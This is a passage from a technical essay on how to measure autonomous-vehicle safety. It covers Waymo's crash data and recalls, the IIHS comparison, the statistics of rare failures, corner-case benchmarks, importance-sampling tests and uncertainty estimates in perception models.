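Kalra and Paddock wrote when Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, updated its public crash data in September 2026, the occasion for Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

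| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes in the most serious category than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. Three is a small count, but the difference is too large for chance to explain. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

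These rates are not comparable with Kalra and Paddock's because they measure different things. Waymo's 0.67 per million miles is 67 per 100 million, only slightly lower than the national figure of 77. The national figure is the number of people injured, in all kinds of vehicles and on all roads. Waymo's is the number of its own vehicles that were in a crash in which anyone was hurt, on city streets where crashes are frequent. Its benchmark counts human-driven passenger vehicles in the same way, so two cars that collide add two to the count. Nationally, police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

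Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit every city, but without the correction the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Some of Waymo's cars have nobody on board, which leaves fewer people to injure. However, airbags deploy in empty cars too, and Waymo's rate of crashes with airbag deployment is also 82% lower than the human rate.

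### The insurers' study and its critics

Waymo's staff produced these comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

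The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on a parking lot entrance, while many human drivers don't report crashes at all. Teoh and colleagues read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes from all companies met this standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles. The result depends on these judgments, but even if 50% more Waymo crashes had met the standard, the reduction would still be 53%.

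The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. IIHS attributes the Austin figure to the small sample, since Waymo began only limited operation there in 2024, the last year of the study. For example, if the cars had four crashes where human drivers would also have had four, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two and a half times the human rate. Waymo's later data cover 21 million miles in Austin and show 84% fewer injury crashes. These data concern a different period and a different type of crash, so they don't correct the IIHS result, but they make that result a poor reason to think Austin is especially hard for the cars.

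Critics object to both the data and the standard of comparison. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are far harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues largely agree, and call their own method of reading every description unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS adds that only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. The favorable record therefore covers one company and provides little evidence about perception systems in general.

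Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) considers "safer than humans" too low a standard and points out that the study covers only collisions. The study leaves out cases where a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance, unless a collision results. This omission matters especially for perception, because a car that fails to recognize a school bus has made a dangerous error even if no child is crossing.

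Insurers want claims data. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, still lacked credible figures on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims. However, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest car models. The second comparison partly addresses the complaint about a low standard, since recent cars have more safety features than the average car on the road.

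In 2016, measuring the injury rates of driverless cars through road testing looked almost impractical. Kalra and Paddock expected it to be feasible only if the cars were substantially better than human drivers. Waymo's cars are substantially better, so the miles they have driven were enough to show a lower injury rate on the streets where they operate.

### Deaths: still open

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Any deaths are included among the roughly three crashes in its most serious category, except where the company could not obtain a police report in time. If none of those crashes was fatal, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles by the 3/*r* rule. The limit would be 1.75 with one fatal crash and 2.32 with two. Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo's 271 million miles fall just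 short of the 275 million needed to show a rate no higher than the national figure of 1.09.

That figure is also the wrong benchmark for a robotaxi in a city. It includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile as people on the road overall. Leaving out motorcycles lowers the human rate and increases the miles required, while counting every vehicle in a fatal crash does the opposite. About 137 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough if the properly matched rate were twice 1.09, and 550 million if it were half. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to use them once it has driven enough miles.

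The injury record gives some reason to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's advantage over human drivers grows with severity, from 82% for all injury crashes to 95% for serious ones. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

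But such reconstructions include only the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had struck her, according to Streetsblog. No reconstruction of ordinary crashes would have included that failure. A driverless car could prevent most human errors and still make a rare, deadly error of its own. Such an error would hardly change the injury rate, because it would add only a few crashes to a total of nearly 200.

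### Software that changes

Each software release may alter how often the car crashes, but all these calculations treat the car as one unchanging product. Jang calls every release a discontinuous change in the insured risk. Waymo combines the miles of all its releases and defends this as common practice in research on safety features. Splitting the data would leave too few miles for each release.

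Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every month. Each release then covers about 17 million miles. At the human crash rates in Waymo's benchmark, one would expect 65 injury crashes over that distance, which is plenty for a comparison, but fewer than four of them would be serious. At the national rate, one would expect 0.2 deaths, so the company would replace each release long before anyone could measure its death rate.

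Zhao and colleagues suggest that combining test data from different releases could be justified if a simple backup system prevents most accidents and stays the same while the learned software changes. The overall accident rate may then stay roughly constant. They caution that new software also makes new mistakes, which the backup may not catch.

### Routes and new cities

A measured rate applies to the mix of conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall, so the comparison includes no driving in snow by either its cars or human drivers. The statistics also leave out freeways, where closed lanes led to the company's 2026 recalls. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the public data on human mileage are annual averages.

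Poor performance in conditions that field tests left out can outweigh a good test record, and more testing in the original conditions won't reveal the problem. For example, a hypothetical car might have 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in Phoenix, where its maker tested it, and 20 in snow. The Phoenix figure is less than half the human rate of 1.09. But if the maker expands to colder cities and snow comes to make up 5% of the car's miles, its average rises to almost 1.5, well above the human rate.

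New cities test whether results transfer, and so far Waymo's results have. In its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. It had no serious crashes, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers. This is weak evidence, since average drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

Assessors can count miles driven in one city as partial evidence of a car's safety in another. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, enough for the claim in their earlier example, and then moves to city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A for this car, the car needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million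 needed in A because the assessor no longer has a direct 90% belief about the car in B, only the weaker belief that B is no more dangerous than A.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 summer ones, and beyond a certain point further winter driving adds almost no evidence about summer. Summer tests can't be reused for a winter release in the same way, because a company has no grounds for assuming that winter conditions will be no worse.

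Insurers face the same problem when they price coverage in a new city. Actuaries usually combine a city's own record with the average of all cities, and give the city's record more weight as data accumulate. Jang fitted such a model to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. The model gave the cities' own records weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so the estimates relied more on the shared average. Low weights can mean that a city has few crashes or that the cities resemble one another. Such a resemblance would make results more likely to transfer between cities. But over 90% of the miles came from three metropolitan areas, and by Jang's calculation, it would take about twelve cities to tell whether a learned measure of similarity between them improves the predictions.

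### Miles that are not independent

The formula 3/*r* assumes that each mile is an independent trial. But robotaxis repeatedly drive the same streets with the same software, and a car that handles a junction well one day will probably handle it well the next. In an extreme case, where every ten miles amount to one trial and nine repetitions, 275 million miles provide only as much information as 27.5 million independent miles. Failures may also cluster, because a storm or a faulty map affects many cars at once.

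*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to cases where the assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. It finds that failures can eventually make the assessor more confident in a car. A long run without failures might come from a safe car, or from a dangerous one whose failures arrive in clusters and have not started yet. A few isolated failures are evidence against clustering, which makes the successes between them more informative.

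### Testing on the public

Field tests expose the public to risk before they show whether a car is safe. If a car is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people will die on average during the 275 million miles needed to show that it is no worse, and more will die if it is more dangerous. Test drivers who can take over reduce this risk, but engineers must then work out what would have happened without them. Test drivers also can't prevent every death. An Uber test car with a driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety decisions on the trend in how often test drivers take over, although that trend is useful for planning.

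Supporters of gradual release reply that a company can limit the public's exposure to risk by starting with a few cars in easy conditions and expanding as the evidence improves, using each stage as a test for the next. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) similarly present the crash rates in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* as evidence that, alongside other methods, steadily builds confidence. At the national rate, one would expect fewer than 0.1 deaths over those first 7.1 million miles, so the early stages put few lives at risk. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend pilot studies and regulations that are revised as results come in.

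Delaying the release of driverless cars can also do harm, because human drivers continue to kill people in the meantime. In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves compared 500 scenarios for introducing driverless cars and reported that earlier release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. Their estimate assumes that the cars improve faster once they are on the road. It also assumes that the first cars are already safe enough to release, which needs evidence gathered before release.

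Gradual release is a much better test for common harms than for rare ones. If a new release raised Waymo's injury rate to the human level, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 15 injury crashes a week instead of three, and the company could notice within days. If the release raised only the death rate to the national level, the fleet would average about one death every five months. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough beforehand, through a safety case that combines several kinds of evidence, rather than relying on crash statistics. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process worked. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of reducing test mileage and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

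## What collections of corner cases can and cannot show

Most miles are uneventful, so road testing is a slow way to learn how a car handles unusual situations. Engineers can instead collect such situations and test every new software release on them. A few hundred images can include more loose animals and fallen trees than a car would encounter in years of driving, and the test endangers nobody. But the test only gives the share of these cases that a system passes, and a safety argument has to show how often the system will fail on the road.

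### What counts as a corner case

Corner cases can be rare or unusual in different ways. Breitenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort those for cameras by where the oddity lies:

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The values the camera records | Low sun overexposes the image |
| Object | A kind of object that was not in the training data | A bear stands on the road |
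| Scene | The number or position of familiar objects | A demonstration fills the street |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person suddenly walks into the road |

They also have a domain level, for changes in how the whole environment looks, as when a car trained in Europe drives in the United States. A single image can show a corner case from most of these levels, but a scenario requires video or a simulation.

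In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) instead define an edge case as an unsafe scenario that nobody knows is unsafe, which puts it in area 3 of the ISO 21448 scheme. Under this definition, a scenario stops being an edge case once somebody adds it to a collection and sees the system fail.

Rarity is also different from danger. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2021) uses "critical" for scenarios that could cause harm and therefore need explicit attention. The term covers common scenarios such as a child crossing the street, but not rare, harmless ones such as a bear in a distant field.

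### Two collections and their scores

CODA, a dataset from 2022, contains 1,500 street scenes from three existing driving datasets. Each scene has about four unusual objects, drawn from more than 30 categories. Detectors are scored on average recall, the share of these objects they find, averaged over stricter and looser rules for how well the detector's box must fit the object. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets scored no more than 12.8%.

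SegmentMeIfYouCan, a 2021 benchmark, tests whether software can mark the pixels that belong to an unexpected object. One part has 100 test images with things like animals and strange vehicles, and the other has 327 images of obstacles on the road. The main score is average precision, which is high only if the software marks most of the right pixels and few wrong ones. The second score is how many ordinary pixels the software marks by mistake when it is set to catch 95% of the object pixels. Marking every pixel where an ordinary network had low confidence gave an average precision below 30% on both parts. By 2024 the best methods exceeded 90% on both.

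That is real progress on objects like those in the images. But the score does not measure how many miles a car would drive between overlooked obstacles, because the people who assembled the images decided how often obstacles appear in them.

### Why a pass rate is not a risk

Let λ, known as exposure, be how often a car encounters a given hazard per mile, and *p* the probability that it handles the hazard badly. The rate of dangerous failures is the sum of λ × *p* over all hazards. A collection of corner cases can provide estimates of *p* for the hazards it contains, but not of λ.

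A car's pass rate on a collection of corner cases doesn't determine how often it will fail on the road, because that also depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose a car passes 97 of 100 cases and always fails the other three. If each of those three situations occurs once in 100 million miles, the car will fail about once in 33 million miles. If one of them instead occurs once in 100,000 miles, the car will fail at least that often, which is over 300 times as frequently.

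Failing a corner case may also matter less than it seems. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a camera that misses the vehicle ahead in a single frame because of sudden glare. The tracking software will very likely correct the error, so the car brakes in time, but the miss would still count as a failure in a collection of single images.

A collection also contains only what its makers have encountered or imagined. As Poddey and colleagues argued, the features that matter depend on the car's design, so a set of camera images won't help find roadside metal that confuses a radar. Developers can tune their software to a collection. If they fix every failure they find in it, the next release will get a perfect score, but the risk will have fallen only by the amount those failures contributed. The correct answers for SegmentMeIfYouCan's test images are secret, which makes tuning harder, but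 developers can still submit many versions and keep the best one.

A different objection is that most crashes don't involve corner cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. They conclude that testers should examine basic driving skills too. But unusual conditions could still be more dangerous per mile, since most driving is ordinary as well. If they accounted for 1% of miles and 10% of crashes, they would be 11 times as dangerous per mile as ordinary conditions.

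### Ten hazards or a hundred thousand

Collections of corner cases would still be enough if developers could keep adding and fixing new failures until none remained. Koopman (2018), in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, argues that whether this works depends on how the risk is distributed. It works if a few common types of hazard cause most of the risk, but hardly helps if the risk comes from a "heavy tail" of very many types, each extremely rare.

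Compare two cars that encounter dangerous surprises equally often, once every 100,000 miles. Their developers drive 10 million miles and then fix every type of hazard they have seen:

| | Ten common types | 100,000 rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each type | Once per million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| Expected encounters in 10 million miles | 100 | 100 |
| Types seen | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 |
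| Risk removed by fixing them | Over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| Miles needed to remove half the risk | 0.7 million | 6.9 billion |

The first car has encountered each type about ten times, so the probability that it has not yet encountered a given type is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The second car has encountered about 100 of its 100,000 types. After 100 successful repairs, it will still have a dangerous surprise about every 100,000 miles. Removing half of the second car's risk would take 33 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo's fleet drives.

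A real car probably has both kinds of hazard. With five of the common types and 50,000 of the rare ones, the failure rate would halve during the first 10 million miles and then hardly change. Developers who looked only at the early improvement would expect it to continue.

How much risk repairs remove depends on how many types of hazard each one covers. The 0.1% figure assumes that each rare type needs its own repair, but a car that brakes for any solid object in its lane doesn't need separate repairs for a mattress, a ladder and a bear. Learned models can also generalize from their training examples to similar ones. If each repair removed 1,000 rare types instead of one, 100 repairs could remove most of the risk, provided that they didn't overlap much. Developers can use a collection to help test how widely repairs apply by repairing the software using some of the cases and checking the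 result on others they have held back.

### Estimating the risk from unseen types

Developers don't know in advance which of the two cars they have, but their own records contain a clue. The missing mass is the total probability of the types that have not yet appeared. The mathematician I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ *N*₁ / *N*,

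where *N* is the number of observations and *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once.

If an encounter's type appears nowhere else in the log, that encounter would have surprised someone who had seen all the others. The share of such encounters is *N*₁/*N*, so this is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be a surprise.

For the car with ten common hazards, the log almost certainly contains no type that appears only once, so the estimate is 0 / 100 = 0. The true missing mass is about 0.005%. For the car with 100,000 rare hazards, there is a 95% chance that all 100 encounters are of different types, in which case the estimate is 100 / 100 = 100%. The true value is 99.9%. Dividing the 100 types seen once by that car's 10 million miles gives a rate of one new type every 100,000 miles.

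The missing mass may be above zero even when its estimate is zero. The 3/*r* rule for road tests applies here too, so a log of 100 encounters without any very rare types is compatible with a missing mass of up to about 3%.

The method can estimate the share of unknown objects in front of a camera, which Gansch and Adee assumed to be 10% for illustration. If engineers record 4,000 objects and find 40 types that appear only once, the estimated share of objects of still unseen types is 1%.

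### When the estimate breaks down

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the observations are independent and that future ones will come from the same distribution. Clustered observations violate the first assumption. If one storm floods a street and ten cars from a fleet drive into it, the log contains ten records of flooding. Flooding then no longer counts as a type seen only once, so the estimate is too low.

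People also have to notice the encounters. A car that overlooks a pedestrian on the sidewalk usually drives on without consequences, and nobody logs the error. Engineers then have to decide what counts as a type. If they put everything odd under "strange object", no type will appear only once and the estimate will be zero. If they distinguish a child in a red coat from a child in a blue one, nearly every encounter will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. It is sensible to group encounters that one repair would fix, but engineers can't always tell which ones those are until they try the repair.

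Even a correct estimate counts only frequency, so a type that causes a scratched bumper weighs as much as one that kills.

In an open context, the most doubtful assumption is that the distribution stays the same. Suppose the car with ten common hazards moves to a city that has five additional ones, each occurring once per million miles. Its estimated missing mass was zero, but in the new city it will meet an unfamiliar hazard every 200,000 miles on average. Its developers could not have predicted this from the old log. In Young's terms, only data from elsewhere can reduce this kind of uncertainty. New products such as electric scooters have the same effect even if the car stays in the same city.

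Developers could restart the count after each change, but vehicles drive too few miles on a single software release to reveal very rare hazards or measure a death rate.

### Repairs that may not hold: school buses

The arithmetic above also assumes that a repair removes the whole type of hazard. Waymo's trouble with school buses gives reason to doubt this. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around such a bus near children who were getting off. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

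Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the problem to a change in how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. An existing feature keeps Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, this feature could for the first time make a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on, because the software treated the car as blocking the bus. By this account the cars were responding to the bus, so the filing gives no reason to blame perception. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the problem and no collisions.

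Waymo installed a software fix in all affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that school authorities documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

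The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. Waymo dates the first known incident to September 22, 2025, eight weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came 50 weeks after completion. At a constant weekly rate, about 86% of incidents would have come after the fix. To judge whether it helped, the regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period. That exposure figure is missing, which is also why a pass rate is not an estimate of risk.

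At least one later incident involved something other than the original fault. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No" although the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

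Most collections would list "stopped school bus" as a single entry, but cars can fail it in several ways. A test could confirm that the software no longer tries to get out of the bus's way without checking what happens when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. A heavy tail can therefore exist within a familiar type of situation as well as among exotic ones.

### Closed freeways and flooded roads

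Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones had a similar history. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended in July, lists one event on April 11 and five on April 19 in which cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars respond better to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

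According to the filing, failed recognition caused the Phoenix events. The filing is less definite about San Francisco, where the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The remedy improves recognition, gives construction zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when the software detects that it may be in a construction zone. These events also illustrate how clusters distort a Good–Turing estimate, since they involved 13 cars but occurred on only three dates.

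NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. A collection of flood images would have tested whether the cars could detect the hazard, but the fault was in how they responded to it.

### Searching for failures

Developers can search for difficult cases in simulation instead of waiting to meet them. Karunakaran and colleagues let a learning program control a pedestrian who crosses in front of a simulated car. The program earns a reward whenever the car is closer to the pedestrian than a standard formula for safe distance allows. It starts with random walking speeds and learns over up to 10,000 runs which movements bring the car too close. Developers can then study these failures.

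The proposed measure of safety is the share of runs that the car passes. This measure has the same problem as fixed collections, because the runs are not weighted by how often such situations occur on the road. The pedestrian can move at up to 10 meters per second, close to the speed of an Olympic sprinter, and a run at that speed counts as much as one at a normal walking pace. As the program gets better at causing failures, the pass rate will also tend to fall, even though the car has not changed.

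### Weighting tests by exposure

Liu and colleagues solve this problem with importance sampling, which means testing difficult situations more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. They first build a simulation of ordinary traffic from recorded driving. At critical moments, the simulator makes the most threatening nearby vehicle more likely to do something dangerous. Each test run *x* then receives the weight

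*W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

where *P* is its probability in ordinary traffic and *q* its probability in the modified simulation. The estimated crash rate is the weighted average over all runs.

If a dangerous maneuver is 1,000 times as frequent in the simulator as on the road, each crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. A car that has 100 such crashes in a million simulated miles therefore has an estimated rate of 0.1 per million miles. At the maneuver's real frequency, a tester would need a billion miles to see 100 of these crashes. In this idealized example, the method reduces the mileage by a factor of 1,000, and it estimates a crash rate instead of giving a pass or fail result.

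Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried this on Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use. They also gave it a conventional test of 14 driving skills, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared. Autoware passed six. A single collision meant failing a skill, so Autoware failed both unprotected left turns, where it collided in 2.6% of cases, and pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, where it collided in 79%. The testers deliberately chose more of the difficult cases, so neither percentage is the probability of a collision in real traffic.

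The weighted test covered about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and gave a rate of 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Nobody could have derived that rate from "six out of 14". The laps also exposed failures that the testers had not been looking for. In one, a car entering a small roundabout made Autoware replan its path and get stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. The laps also showed that Autoware ignores red lights when it predicts what other cars will do, a limitation its manual already listed.

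This trial does not show how well the method works for a safe car. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, a tester would see 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles of ordinary, unweighted simulation. Reducing the mileage would matter for a car as safe as a human driver, because seeing 100 crashes would then take 33 million miles.

The trial also left out perception. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all objects instead of simulated camera and lidar data, so the crash rate excludes crashes caused by missing a pedestrian or detecting an object that wasn't there. Testing perception would require realistic sensor data, which they consider an open problem, along with realistic human behavior.

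Whether the weights are correct depends on the model of ordinary traffic. If the model makes closed freeway lanes ten times too rare, their contribution to the crash rate will be about ten times too small. If it contains no scooters, none will appear in testing. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. But Liu and colleagues had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match real crash data, so this agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right.

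### Checking that known conditions are covered

Developers can at least check that their perception test images cover the conditions they already consider dangerous. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) divides a pool of images into "risk slices" such as night, glare, crowds, small or distant pedestrians, and pedestrians close to vehicles. A language model suggests slices and an engineer reviews them. Each slice has a weight that reflects how severe a miss would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard detection is, and how much people might rely on a good average score. The method selects the images with the highest total weight for close inspection and reports which slices have too few images to support a conclusion.

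In a trial with 1,000 street images, Hüger selected 200 by this weighted method and 200 at random. A missed pedestrian in a risk slice appeared in 98.5% of the weighted selection and 34.0% of the random one.

The gain is much smaller than these figures suggest. An image counts as a discovery only if it belongs to a slice, and 634 of the 1,000 images belong to none. A random selection of 200 would therefore contain about 73 eligible images, and Hüger's random selection contained 68 discoveries. So the detector missed someone in roughly 93% of the eligible random images, close to the 98.5% in the weighted selection. It did slightly better per pedestrian on the supposedly harder weighted selection, missing 87.3% of people compared with 95.5% in the random one. The detector was very small and missed almost everyone, so the trial provides little evidence of how much the method would help with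 a good one.

Several of the slices also depend on the detector's own output. The software labels an image "small pedestrian" if the detector finds a small person in it. If the detector misses everyone in an image, the image may not be in any slice, and the method will then not prioritize it. Hüger acknowledges that such labels can share the detector's weaknesses. Independent labels from people or a lidar would avoid this problem but cost more.

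The coverage report is more useful than the discovery rate. The pool contained only two images taken at night and three with glare. The weighted selection included both night images but none with glare, although a simple hand-written rule found all three. An average score would have hidden these gaps, whereas engineers can see from a count for each slice that they need to record more at night. Even if the detector had found every pedestrian in both night images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate per night image would still be 78%.

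## Uncertainty reported by the perception model itself

Tests before release leave gaps. Hüger's pool of 1,000 street images, for example, had only two taken at night. A car that encounters conditions the tests missed could still act cautiously if its detector attached a reliable uncertainty estimate to each output. Engineers can produce such estimates in several ways.

These estimates cover only some sources of perceptual uncertainty. Czarnecki and Salay list seven: vague definitions of the objects, gaps in the training scenes, scenes that hide the object, sensor limits, labeling mistakes, doubt about what the model has learned, and doubt about whether operating conditions resemble those in training. They propose run-time confidence measures only for doubt about what the model has learned.

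### What a detector can be uncertain about

A detector can be uncertain about whether an object exists, what class it belongs to, where it is and how big it is. The natural measure is a probability for existence and class, and a spread for position and size, such as "20 meters away, give or take half a meter". *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) describes each object by a box with three center coordinates, a length, a width, a height and a heading. Its detector outputs a variance for each coordinate and dimension. It uses a distribution on a circle for the heading, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction.

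Many detectors combine existence and class in a single score. A low score for "pedestrian" may then mean that the box is empty or that it contains a cyclist. A car should brake for a cyclist but not for an empty road, so the planner needs to distinguish these cases.

The detector reports these uncertainties only for the boxes it draws, so a pedestrian without a box has no uncertainty estimate. This makes it much easier to use the estimates to flag a possible false detection than a missed object.

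### Why a softmax score is not a probability of being right

A classifier first computes a raw score *z* for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

With raw scores of 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist", the softmax score for "pedestrian" is 88%. Doubling the raw scores for every image raises this to 98% without changing which class the network picks for any image. Measuring the network's accuracy therefore cannot show which percentage is appropriate.

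Training tends to make a network's reported confidence too high. It usually minimizes −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A network that already classifies all its training images correctly can still reduce −ln *p* by enlarging its raw scores, so its confidence approaches 100% even if its accuracy on new images does not improve. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the listed classes. If scooter riders are not a listed class, the network must still spread the full probability over "pedestrian", "cyclist" and the other listed classes when it sees one. Some detectors score each class separately, which allows all the scores to be low, but nothing guarantees that they will be low for a scooter rider.

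Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) therefore call softmax outputs "pseudo-probabilities" in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*. According to *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the confidence of modern networks often fails to match their accuracy, and that temperature scaling can correct this after training. Temperature scaling divides all raw scores by a constant *T*, which engineers choose using labeled images not used in training. In the example, *T* = 2 would bring 98% back to 88%.

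### Predicting a variance

For position and size, a network can learn to output its own expected error. Beside the estimate *x̂* of a coordinate, it outputs a variance σ², and training minimizes

(*x̂* − *x*₀)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²,

where *x*₀ is the true value. The first term penalizes errors that are large compared with the stated spread, and the second penalizes a large spread. Suppose the estimate is off by 1 meter. The loss is 1.31 if the network put σ at 0.5 meters, 0.50 at 1 meter and 1.15 at 3 meters, so it is lowest when the stated spread matches the error. The network cannot foresee its error on an individual object, but it can learn that its errors are larger for distant or half-hidden ones.

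This method needs only a few additional outputs and a single pass through the network, so it adds almost no computation at run time. The predicted variance is meant to capture aleatory uncertainty, but it is also learned and may be as wrong as the predicted position when the input is unlike the training data.

### Repeating the prediction: dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. Both make several predictions for the same image and measure how much the predictions differ.

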